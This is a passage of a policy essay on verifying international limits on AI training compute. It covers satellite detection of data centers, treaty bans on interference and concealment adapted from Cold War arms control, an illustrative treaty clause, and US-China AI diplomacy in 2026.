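| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 130–210 megawatts |

Satellites could therefore find most single sites capable of the two largest runs, but they could not reliably find a site capable of only 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. A year-long run would need about a quarter as many chips, so a site for 10²⁶ operations would also need less than 10 megawatts.

Harack and colleagues make a deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, monitors would have to find small sites to enforce even a high limit.

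Deliberate concealment, including underground construction, makes data centers harder to observe from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten say that monitors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Chip records could not rule one out either. If a million unaccounted-for chips each performed like an H100, together they could carry out about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, six times the highest proposed limit. That figure is an upper bound, and the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place, but it is too high to rule out a serious violation.

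Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other evidence. They also point out that concealment is expensive and risky, because unusual construction costs more and involves more people, any of whom might talk. Satellite surveillance may force a violator to accept that expense and risk even if it finds nothing.

### Which limits outside evidence could support

NTM could best verify a freeze on building large data centers, because construction is slow and conspicuous. They could also help check a limit on the number, location or electrical capacity of large sites. Capacity estimates are rough, so a capacity limit would need a margin for error. If a treaty allowed 100 megawatts per site, an estimate of 110 would not establish a violation, but an estimate of 300 would justify a question.

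Limits based on what can be seen from outside would be crude. Observers cannot reliably tell AI data centers from other large computing sites by their cooling units and substations, so the parties would have to limit all large data centers or declare which ones held AI chips. A fixed limit on megawatts would also allow more computing each time chips improved.

A limit on total AI compute would need more cooperation. Satellites could show whether a declared site had roughly enough power for the chips its owner had reported, and might reveal an undeclared one. Someone would still have to count and identify the chips, either inside the data center or as they left the factory.

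NTM could do very little to verify limits on the size of a training run, or rules that require a model to pass safety tests before release. Such limits and rules concern what a site does, and compliant and non-compliant sites can look identical. An observer might infer that a site was too small for a forbidden run, but evidence about a site large enough for one would have to come from inside. Baker and colleagues propose collecting that evidence with security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies could provide independent checks.

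Most of the technical methods are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Until then, satellites could show a government that its rival had built a site capable of a forbidden training run, but not whether the run had taken place.

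## What a ban on interference and concealment would say for AI

Researchers began connecting the bans on interference and concealment to AI in 2023, usually in a sentence or two. The fullest attempt at treaty language copies its main sentences from the 1972 SALT I agreements. Those sentences do not fit data centers very well, because the negotiators wrote them for missile silos, which governments owned and which stood in the open unless someone covered them. A data center usually belongs to a company, and most of what matters in it is under a roof from the day it opens.

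### The proposals so far

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists bans on interference and concealment among the methods that make other monitoring more reliable. His examples of forbidden acts are jamming satellites and putting nets over mobile missiles. His lessons for AI focus on mechanisms built into chips. A year later, Wasil and colleagues applied the precedent to AI in a single sentence, writing that commitments like START's could make remote sensing of data centers more effective by "ensuring non-interference and facilitating data exchange".

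The main studies of 2025 focus on measures other than a ban on interference and concealment. Harack and colleagues, for example, concentrate on hardware inside data centers, where a promise not to interfere with satellites would make little difference. In 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommended that a multilateral AI treaty not obstruct national technical means, but they did not draft a clause.

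Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a ban on interference and concealment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Under Article X, each party promises to use its national technical means (NTM) lawfully, not to interfere with the NTM of others, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". They say they borrowed language from the ABM Treaty, but they left out its exemption for current construction and other practices without replacing it.

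An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft contains the same promises, along with detailed articles on chips.

### Which means to protect

The US-Soviet treaties never defined national technical means. MIRI's draft defines them as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification. Satellites and receivers outside the other country's territory fit the old meaning, but "cyber" does not, and including it creates problems in the rest of the article.

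Suppose Chinese officials break into an American company's network to see whether it is training a forbidden model. If the treaty protects this intrusion, closing the security hole would count as interference with verification, and encrypting files would count as concealment. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by protecting only NTM that a party uses in accordance with international law. But governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer is unlawful if the intruder only collects information, so they would still disagree about whether the treaty protects this intrusion.

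The *Tentative Draft* also lets a party use cyber operations to sabotage forbidden AI development as a last resort. An intruder who can read a company's files can often alter them too, so a security team that found one could not tell whether the intruder was there for verification or sabotage.

Human agents raise the same problem, since arresting a spy would count as interference. Wasil and colleagues' broad list of NTM would cover them, because it includes electricity data that a government obtains by espionage. Baker lists human sources separately, which is a better model for a treaty. Scher and colleagues also give whistleblowers their own provisions, which ban retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that would silence them, and offer them asylum.

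A clause for AI should therefore protect sensors that operate from outside the other party's territory and neither permit nor forbid other kinds of spying. It could borrow the word "multinational" from the CFE Treaty to cover satellites that several states share. It should also mention commercial satellites, because much of the published evidence on data centers comes from them and most governments have no imaging satellites of their own.

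### Which acts count as interference

American officials thought START I's promise of non-interference barred a party from destroying, blinding or jamming the other's NTM. All three acts would matter just as much in an AI agreement. Hacking a satellite or its ground station has much the same effect as jamming it, so negotiators could add hacking to the list.

Pressure on companies that sell satellite images is a less obvious form of interference. A government could order the companies it regulates to blur images of its data centers or stop selling them. No satellite would stop working, so the old treaty wording would not clearly apply. The United States and China could rely on their own satellites, but a smaller party might lose its only source of images.

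The two old promises also leave out deception. A government could fill an empty hall with electric heaters to make it look like a busy data center, without interfering with a foreign satellite or hiding anything. Twenty convincing decoys like this could use up the other side's challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) for a year, because MIRI's draft allows at most 20 a year in one party's territory.

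### Which concealment to ban

Under MIRI's wording, a lawyer could argue that almost every data center breaks the agreement. Companies deliberately encrypt the data that travels between their buildings, which stops foreign governments that intercept it from learning what the computers are doing. The company's government would answer that the encryption is meant to keep out thieves. The two governments would then be arguing about purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Minuteman shelters.

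A ban on deliberate concealment also could not sensibly stop a company from buying more efficient chips to save on electricity, even though such chips make data centers harder to find. They need less electricity for the same work, so they give off less heat. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on such chips partly because they would make a secret data center easier to conceal. Regular declarations could at least record the change to more efficient chips.

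None of the old exemptions would work well on its own. SALT I's exemption for current practices would protect whatever was already customary when an AI treaty was signed, including Amazon's data center design with no obvious cooling equipment. START I could exempt ICBM bases broadly because the owner also had to limit garage space and open the roofs on request.

An AI treaty could follow START I's approach by letting a party cover whatever it liked at a declared data center, as long as the declaration described the power supply and cooling. The ban on concealment would still apply to large undeclared data centers. The other government would only have to check whether a site was on the list, so nobody would have to prove why a roof was there. The drawback is that parties would have to declare every large data center, including those with no AI chips, since outsiders cannot tell which ones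 have them.

Military sites are the hardest to fit into this scheme. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that states may take military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence. A government that fears such an attack has a legitimate reason to put its computers in a tunnel, much as it had to put missiles on trucks. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and the *Tentative Draft* tells parties to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Both measures would reduce the number of secret installations in dispute. At the remaining sites, the government could keep its tunnel but would have to declare it.

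Companies will want an exemption for trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. A general exemption would defeat the ban, because a company can call almost anything a trade secret, including how many chips it owns. A safer treaty would list the few facts a party must disclose, such as location, electrical capacity, cooling capacity and number of chips, and protect everything else.

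Encryption needs similar treatment. START I's near-total ban on it would go too far for AI, because a data center may be handling hospital and bank records. An AI agreement could allow ordinary encryption but require operators to produce a separate set of readable records.

### What would take the place of telemetry

A data center sends out nothing comparable to a missile's telemetry, so a concealment ban would have no signal to keep readable. The parties would have to create the evidence and hand it over.

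The simplest evidence is a list of chips. The *Tentative Draft* requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Each party has 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. New START, by comparison, required a full database only twice a year.

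Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes similar reports from companies, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, collects from nuclear facilities. Each company would confidentially report its chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea as hard to implement at present because no central body exists that could require the reports.

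Even false declarations can be useful, because a liar has to keep the details consistent. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, although the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Investigators could compare a register of chips with the manufacturers' sales records in the same way.

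A register shows what a site is capable of, but not how it was used. To account for use, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps records of its workloads, the jobs its chips run. The operator shows that these jobs took up nearly all the time the chips were available, leaving too little for a forbidden training run.

The share of chip time an operator could leave unexplained depends on the limit on training runs. A site with 16,000 H100-equivalents has about 34.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the chips reach 40 percent of their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, as in the earlier calculations, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 90 percent of the available time. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size takes a tenth as long,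 so the operator would have to account for about 99 percent. A 2 percent error in the power readings used to check the total could then hide a violation.

The operator could also lie about what the jobs were. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the other side rerun some of them in a data center that both sides trust not to leak. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 equally sized jobs and lies about 10 of them. If the other side picks 100 at random to rerun, it has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one false one. If the operator picks the 100, it can leave out every job it lied about.

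The three older rules on telemetry would lead to quite different arrangements for these records.

| Treaty | Rule for missile tests | Equivalent for data centers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Data must be readable if the other side needs it for verification | Operators disclose only the records needed for verification | Only the operator knows what the other records contain |
| START I | Nearly everything must be readable, and the tester hands over tapes | Operators hand over power data and workload records for every large site | The records may reveal AI models and customers' data |
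| New START | The parties agree each year on a few tests to share | The parties agree on a number of jobs to rerun | The owner may offer only harmless jobs |

Combining the START I and New START approaches looks best. The parties could follow START I for totals by sharing complete chip registers and power data, which reveal fairly little about any particular job. They could follow New START for the contents of jobs by opening a limited number to inspection, but the verifying side should choose which ones.

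Checking some rules would require closer examination of the training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a rule that computer code may make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data. Chip registers, power readings and a ban on concealment from satellites would not help check compliance with this rule, so someone would have to identify and classify the data.

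### Who hears complaints

The Standing Consultative Commission could not rule on complaints, and the complaint about the Minuteman shelters took about six years to resolve. MIRI's draft requires a party to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because AI develops so quickly. Even five days may be too long to stop a violation, since a 100-megawatt site could complete 10²⁵ operations in one or two days. The chips and power records would remain, so the complaint could still lead to a finding.

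If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to an executive council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so each country could veto an inspection of its own sites. For these two countries, the council would work much like the old commission, with faster deadlines. The other parties would have less protection, because the two members could together order an inspection against their wishes. The *Tentative Draft* had no such veto, because its 15-member council could approve an inspection by majority vote.

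Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an unexplained anomaly in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that some inspections could begin without an accusation. They point out that governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. Automatic inspections would work only if the parties had already agreed to supply the data.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. This would be especially useful for concealment, because the Soviet and American commissioners argued about intentions, which neither could prove. It is much easier to establish whether a government answered a request by a deadline.

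### Companies and sites abroad

MIRI's concealment ban applies to what "each Party" does, as the 1972 ban did. If a company disguised its cooling equipment without telling its government, the government could say that it had concealed nothing. In general, international law does not hold a state responsible for a private company's acts unless the state directs or controls them. MIRI's article on training runs avoids this problem by requiring each party to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits, and the article on concealment needs a similar duty.

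When a company operates a data center abroad, either of two governments might be responsible for it. If an American company operates one in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates can send officials into the building, but the United States has more power over the company and its supply of American chips. An agreement that covered only the parties' territory would not cover the site if the Emirates had not joined.

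The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues quote as a model, allows challenge inspections in a party's territory and in any other place under its "jurisdiction or control". That wording would probably cover a data center that a government ran abroad, but it is less clear that it would cover one owned by a private company. The simplest solution is to require the host government to provide access and the company's home government to make the company cooperate. A host that had not joined the treaty could refuse to admit inspectors, but the company would still have to hand over its records.

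Customers complicate this, because they may be in a third country and never see the building. In their notes on banned research, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. They hold each state responsible for its own part. The duty not to conceal belongs with whoever operates the building, because a customer who rents chips over the internet has no say in how the building is cooled.

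### An illustrative clause and two test cases

The following clause is the author's own illustration. No government or institute has proposed it.

> 1. Each Party may verify this Agreement with satellites and other sensors that it operates, shares or hires outside other Parties' territory, in accordance with international law. This article does not protect intrusion into computers or the use of human agents.
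> 2. No Party shall damage, hack, jam, blind or deceive these sensors, or restrict the sale of their images of data centers.
> 3. Each Party shall declare every data center designed for more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment, before construction begins or, for existing sites, within 120 days. It shall state the location, the electrical and cooling capacity, and the number and type of AI chips, and shall update these figures every 90 days.
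> 4. No Party shall hide such a data center, its power supply or its cooling from these sensors. Roofs, walls, security measures and encryption at a declared data center do not break this rule if the Party shows the power and cooling equipment on request.
> 5. A Party shall answer a question about a suspected data center within five days. If the questioner still has doubts, the Party shall admit inspectors to the power and cooling equipment within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Refusal is a violation.
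> 6. Each Party shall make companies comply with this article in its territory, and at data centers abroad that its companies operate.

For the first test, suppose a satellite photographs a new windowless hall at a declared site. Under the 1972 wording, the owner could correctly call windowless walls a current construction practice. The walls wouldn't matter under this clause, because the other side would check whether the owner had declared the hall before breaking ground. Pictures of the open foundations would help date the start of work.

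If the owner had declared the new hall, analysts would compare the cooling equipment with the declared capacity. If the declaration gave 100 megawatts for the whole site, an estimate of 120 would be within the usual error, but 200 would justify questioning the owner. If the equipment were indoors, analysts could not make an estimate from satellite images, and the owner would have to show the equipment. Analysts would still need workload records to rule out a forbidden job in the new hall.

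For the second test, suppose an undeclared building beside a river looks like a refrigerated warehouse but holds 30 megawatts of computers and pumps their heat into the water, a method of evasion that Wasil and colleagues list. The case would be easy if someone could establish that the building was a data center. The party should have declared it, so it would get no exemption, whatever its motives.

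Finding the building would be as hard as before. A foreign government would need some reason to ask about it, perhaps a substation too large for a warehouse. The owner's government would presumably reply that the building stored frozen food. Inspectors could then arrive within a day. A crew could switch off the computers by then but would struggle to remove the transformers and pumps. If the owner's government refused to let the inspectors in, the foreign government could prove the refusal even if it never proved what was inside. If the building really did store frozen food, the inspection would take a day of the owner's time, and the owner could show the inspectors the refrigeration compressors.

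A more careful violator would divide the computers among four sites of 7.5 megawatts each. All four would fall below the threshold, so neither the duty to declare nor the ban on hiding would apply. Under the assumptions used earlier, each site could still complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 16 to 25 days. Negotiators could lower the threshold to cover such sites, but parties would then depend mainly on chip records and informants to find undeclared ones.

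## Whether governments would accept such a ban

A government that accepted a clause like this would have to show a rival where its computers were and how much power they used. Arms control talks have often failed over this kind of exposure, even when both sides would have gained from a limit.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that these failures occur because inspectors would learn more than whether a government was complying, such as how to attack the base they were visiting. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

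### The trade-off between transparency and security

An agreement therefore needs monitoring good enough that a state would not gain by cheating (the transparency requirement). But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret weapons program. The program costs k and has a probability λ of producing a weapon in a given period. The weapon would be worth G. If the program produces nothing, the other side still has a probability τ of discovering it. The government loses the benefits of the agreement, worth S, if the other side discovers the program or if the program succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the government does better by complying when:

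S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

With invented values of S = 10, G = 25, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the right side is 4, and complying is the better choice if the other side has at least a 25 percent chance of discovering the program. If the program is quicker, so that λ is 0.3, that chance must be at least 50 percent.

Suppose the government can safely allow monitoring with a 40 percent chance of discovery, but any more openness would tempt its rival to attack. The two sides can then agree on the slower weapon but not on the faster one. AI is probably closer to the faster weapon, since a large data center could pass the European threshold within days.

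In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance. They show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. But they also assume that one side can compensate the other for giving up a weapon. It is hard to say what China could offer the United States for giving up a lead in AI that Washington expected to be decisive.

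### Iraq, battleships and a missile factory

Iraq is the most troubling of the historical cases. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear the inspectors. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

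A rule that treats refusing an inspection as a violation, like the illustrative clause above, would have put Iraq in violation over sites that held no banned weapons. Such a rule is fair only if the requested inspection is narrow enough for an honest government to accept.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in open shipyards, and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections because a factory making commercial planes could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen. A data center is large and slow to build, like a battleship, but it has both civilian and military uses, like an aircraft factory.

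The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. American officials later proposed monitoring just one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after deciding that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

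These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because Coe and Vaynman chose them and judged the severity of the trade-off mostly from what officials said. An official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons has a motive to complain about spying. The arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that does not mean the trade-off caused 40 percent of the failures.

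### How much data center monitoring would reveal

Civilian uses make the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for technology in general, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses its comparison of missile silos and biotechnology to think about AI. A silo is easy to recognize and has few other secrets nearby. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of trade secrets. Daley puts large AI data centers somewhere in between.

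The parts of a ban on interference and concealment, and the records it would need, differ a good deal in what they expose.

| Commitment | What the other side could check | What else it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not interfering with satellites | The number and rough size of visible sites | Little that it could not photograph anyway |
| Not hiding large data centers | Sites that would otherwise escape notice | Where to find military computers |
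| Declaring chips | Total computing capacity | How fast the country could expand, and where it gets its chips |
| Sharing workload records | Whether a forbidden training run took place | How a company trains its models, and which jobs are military |

Governments would therefore find it easiest to accept the commitments that help least with limits on training runs. The ban on concealment is a larger concession than it looks. Coe and Vaynman count acting without concealment as one way a state can open itself to monitoring, though they also class SALT I, which banned concealment, as an agreement that relied on unilateral monitoring.

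Daley worries that better technology could make agreement harder. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run from power readings can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, and a rival could store the readings for a more capable system to analyze later. A government that fears this will share less data. Opponents of the agreement will then point to the missing data and demand more intrusive checks, which will increase the fear of spying.

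Something similar happened in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A cheater could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and about whether the cavity could be dug unnoticed. Opponents of the ban emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater. Opponents of a compute limit could do the same when arguing about hidden data centers.

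Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm what the other side collected and kept. He cites research that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government. He also wants both countries' experts to test the methods together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. The missile factory sensor suggests that the cycle Daley describes is avoidable, at least where one measurement is enough, though a training run may need several.

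### Whether visibility invites attack

A list of data centers with their power supplies and cooling would also be a target list. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any government's bid to dominate AI, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. MIRI's proposal also contemplates military action.

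Fear of attack has shaped agreements before. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear program provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but this monitoring did not cover the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman attribute the omission to the risk that access to the bases could have given the United States targeting information. Governments might insist on a similar exemption for military data centers, which would give a violator an obvious place to conduct a forbidden training run.

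The objection is weaker for ordinary commercial sites, because Epoch AI has already found many of them and an attacker could do the same. Inspecting indoor cooling equipment would reveal more than satellite pictures do, since a saboteur could learn which pumps to disable. Negotiators could limit that risk by requiring owners to declare capacities but not floor plans.

They could also pair the list with a promise not to attack. In December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them, with latitude and longitude, every January 1. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including the January after their armed conflict of May 2025. The agreement has no inspections, so neither country can confirm that the other's list is complete.

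The precedent shows that hostile governments will hand over coordinates if the list brings some protection. It is weaker evidence that the promise prevents attacks, because bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across a region that both countries share, which gives each another reason not to do it. An attack on a data center would not carry that danger.

A promise not to attack declared data centers would at least give a government a reason to declare them. But it would conflict with any plan to uphold a limit on AI by force. The parties could agree that a site loses its protection once it breaks the rules, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. If each government could decide for itself, the promise would protect a data center only until a rival accused its owner of cheating.

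### Unequal openness

American companies announce their data centers, apply for permits and argue with local residents in public, while China publishes less about its own. American critics could therefore object that China would find it easier to cheat. Coe and Vaynman found that the same imbalance in openness led the United States to favor inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union to resist them.

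The ban would appeal to Washington because China would have to reveal more that was not already public. Beijing would be harder to persuade for the same reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials valued talks on AI safety partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little in them.

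Chips make the imbalance worse. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it added restrictions on Chinese companies that rent them in overseas data centers. A Chinese chip register would show Washington which American chips had reached China despite these restrictions, and how close Chinese companies were to replacing them. Beijing could reasonably expect the Americans to use the register to tighten their controls.

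Washington could relax its export controls in exchange for the register. In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted a concealment ban as part of a package that also limited American missile defenses. But the United States kept export controls out of its September proposal for an AI alert system, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Selling China more chips would also seem to conflict with the goal of limiting AI.

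### Two doubts about usefulness

Skeptics could say that the promise not to interfere protects satellite monitoring that would happen anyway. The United States and China will photograph each other's data centers with or without a treaty, and self-interest probably did more than the old clauses to keep Cold War satellites safe. The best answer is that the concealment ban would change what governments do on the ground. The promise not to interfere might also prevent some jamming.

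A promise not to interfere with satellites would also limit what both militaries could do in a war. A satellite that photographs a data center in Guizhou can photograph warships near Taiwan on another pass. Chinese commanders may want to be able to blind it in a war, and American commanders have the same interest in blinding Chinese satellites that track their ships. The restriction would also be new for China.

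The other doubt is that a concealment ban needs an accompanying limit to verify. Without one, a government can hide a data center without impeding any verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point about arms control in general that two governments have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

Daley proposes an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of runs. An undeclared run would be a violation, and hiding the data center that carried it out could be one too. Such agreements can survive bad relations, as the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches did.

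Daley admits that this works only if neither government expects a short lead to become permanent. If the government in the lead does expect that, giving warning would help its rival catch up. Each government would also have to believe that the other doesn't expect a short lead to become permanent, which is harder to arrange than monitoring.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. In June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who would lead much of the American side's work, said the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

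Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September. They set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

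On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Sharing test methods need not reveal where a data center is or what it is doing, so this part of the dialogue largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security.

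The leaders met for a third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

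Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outside monitoring would be very hard, since a satellite cannot detect whether an officer or a computer chose a target.

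None of these accounts reports a limit on AI compute or a duty to let the other side verify anything. Governments could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious data center, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission to ask about silos. But the commission had treaties to interpret, while the channel has no agreed rules about data centers.

Neither government seems willing to slow down. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Xi speaks more readily about shared safety, but he offers no limit in his published remarks either, and Chinese companies are building their own chip industry to replace American suppliers.

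That could change with domestic politics. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But she is only one representative, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The next chance for Trump and Xi to go further was the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

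### A pledge on its own

The United States and China could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites before they agree on any limit for AI, much as Gleason and Riesbeck proposed for the United States and Russia. Such a promise would not slow anyone's AI development or require either country to admit inspectors. It would also be hard to describe as global governance, because it would only commit two governments to leave each other's satellites alone.

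The promise would do little to help verify AI rules. It would help preserve a source of evidence about construction, and China would acknowledge in writing that foreign satellites may observe its territory. Neither government would have to reveal a data center, and either could build its next one underground. Military commanders on both sides would still object because of those warships, so the promise might be politically difficult for such a modest gain.

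A more useful first step would add a confidential list of data centers above 100 megawatts. Satellites can already find most of these, so the list would reveal few secrets. Each government could test the other's honesty by comparing the list with its own satellite images.

Suppose China has 100 such sites, American analysts already know of 50, and China leaves five off its list. If the five are chosen at random, there is about a 97 percent chance that the Americans know of at least one and will notice that it is missing. China would presumably leave off the sites it had hidden best, so the real chance would be lower. But Chinese officials would not know which 50 the Americans had found, as long as Washington kept quiet about what its satellites could see.
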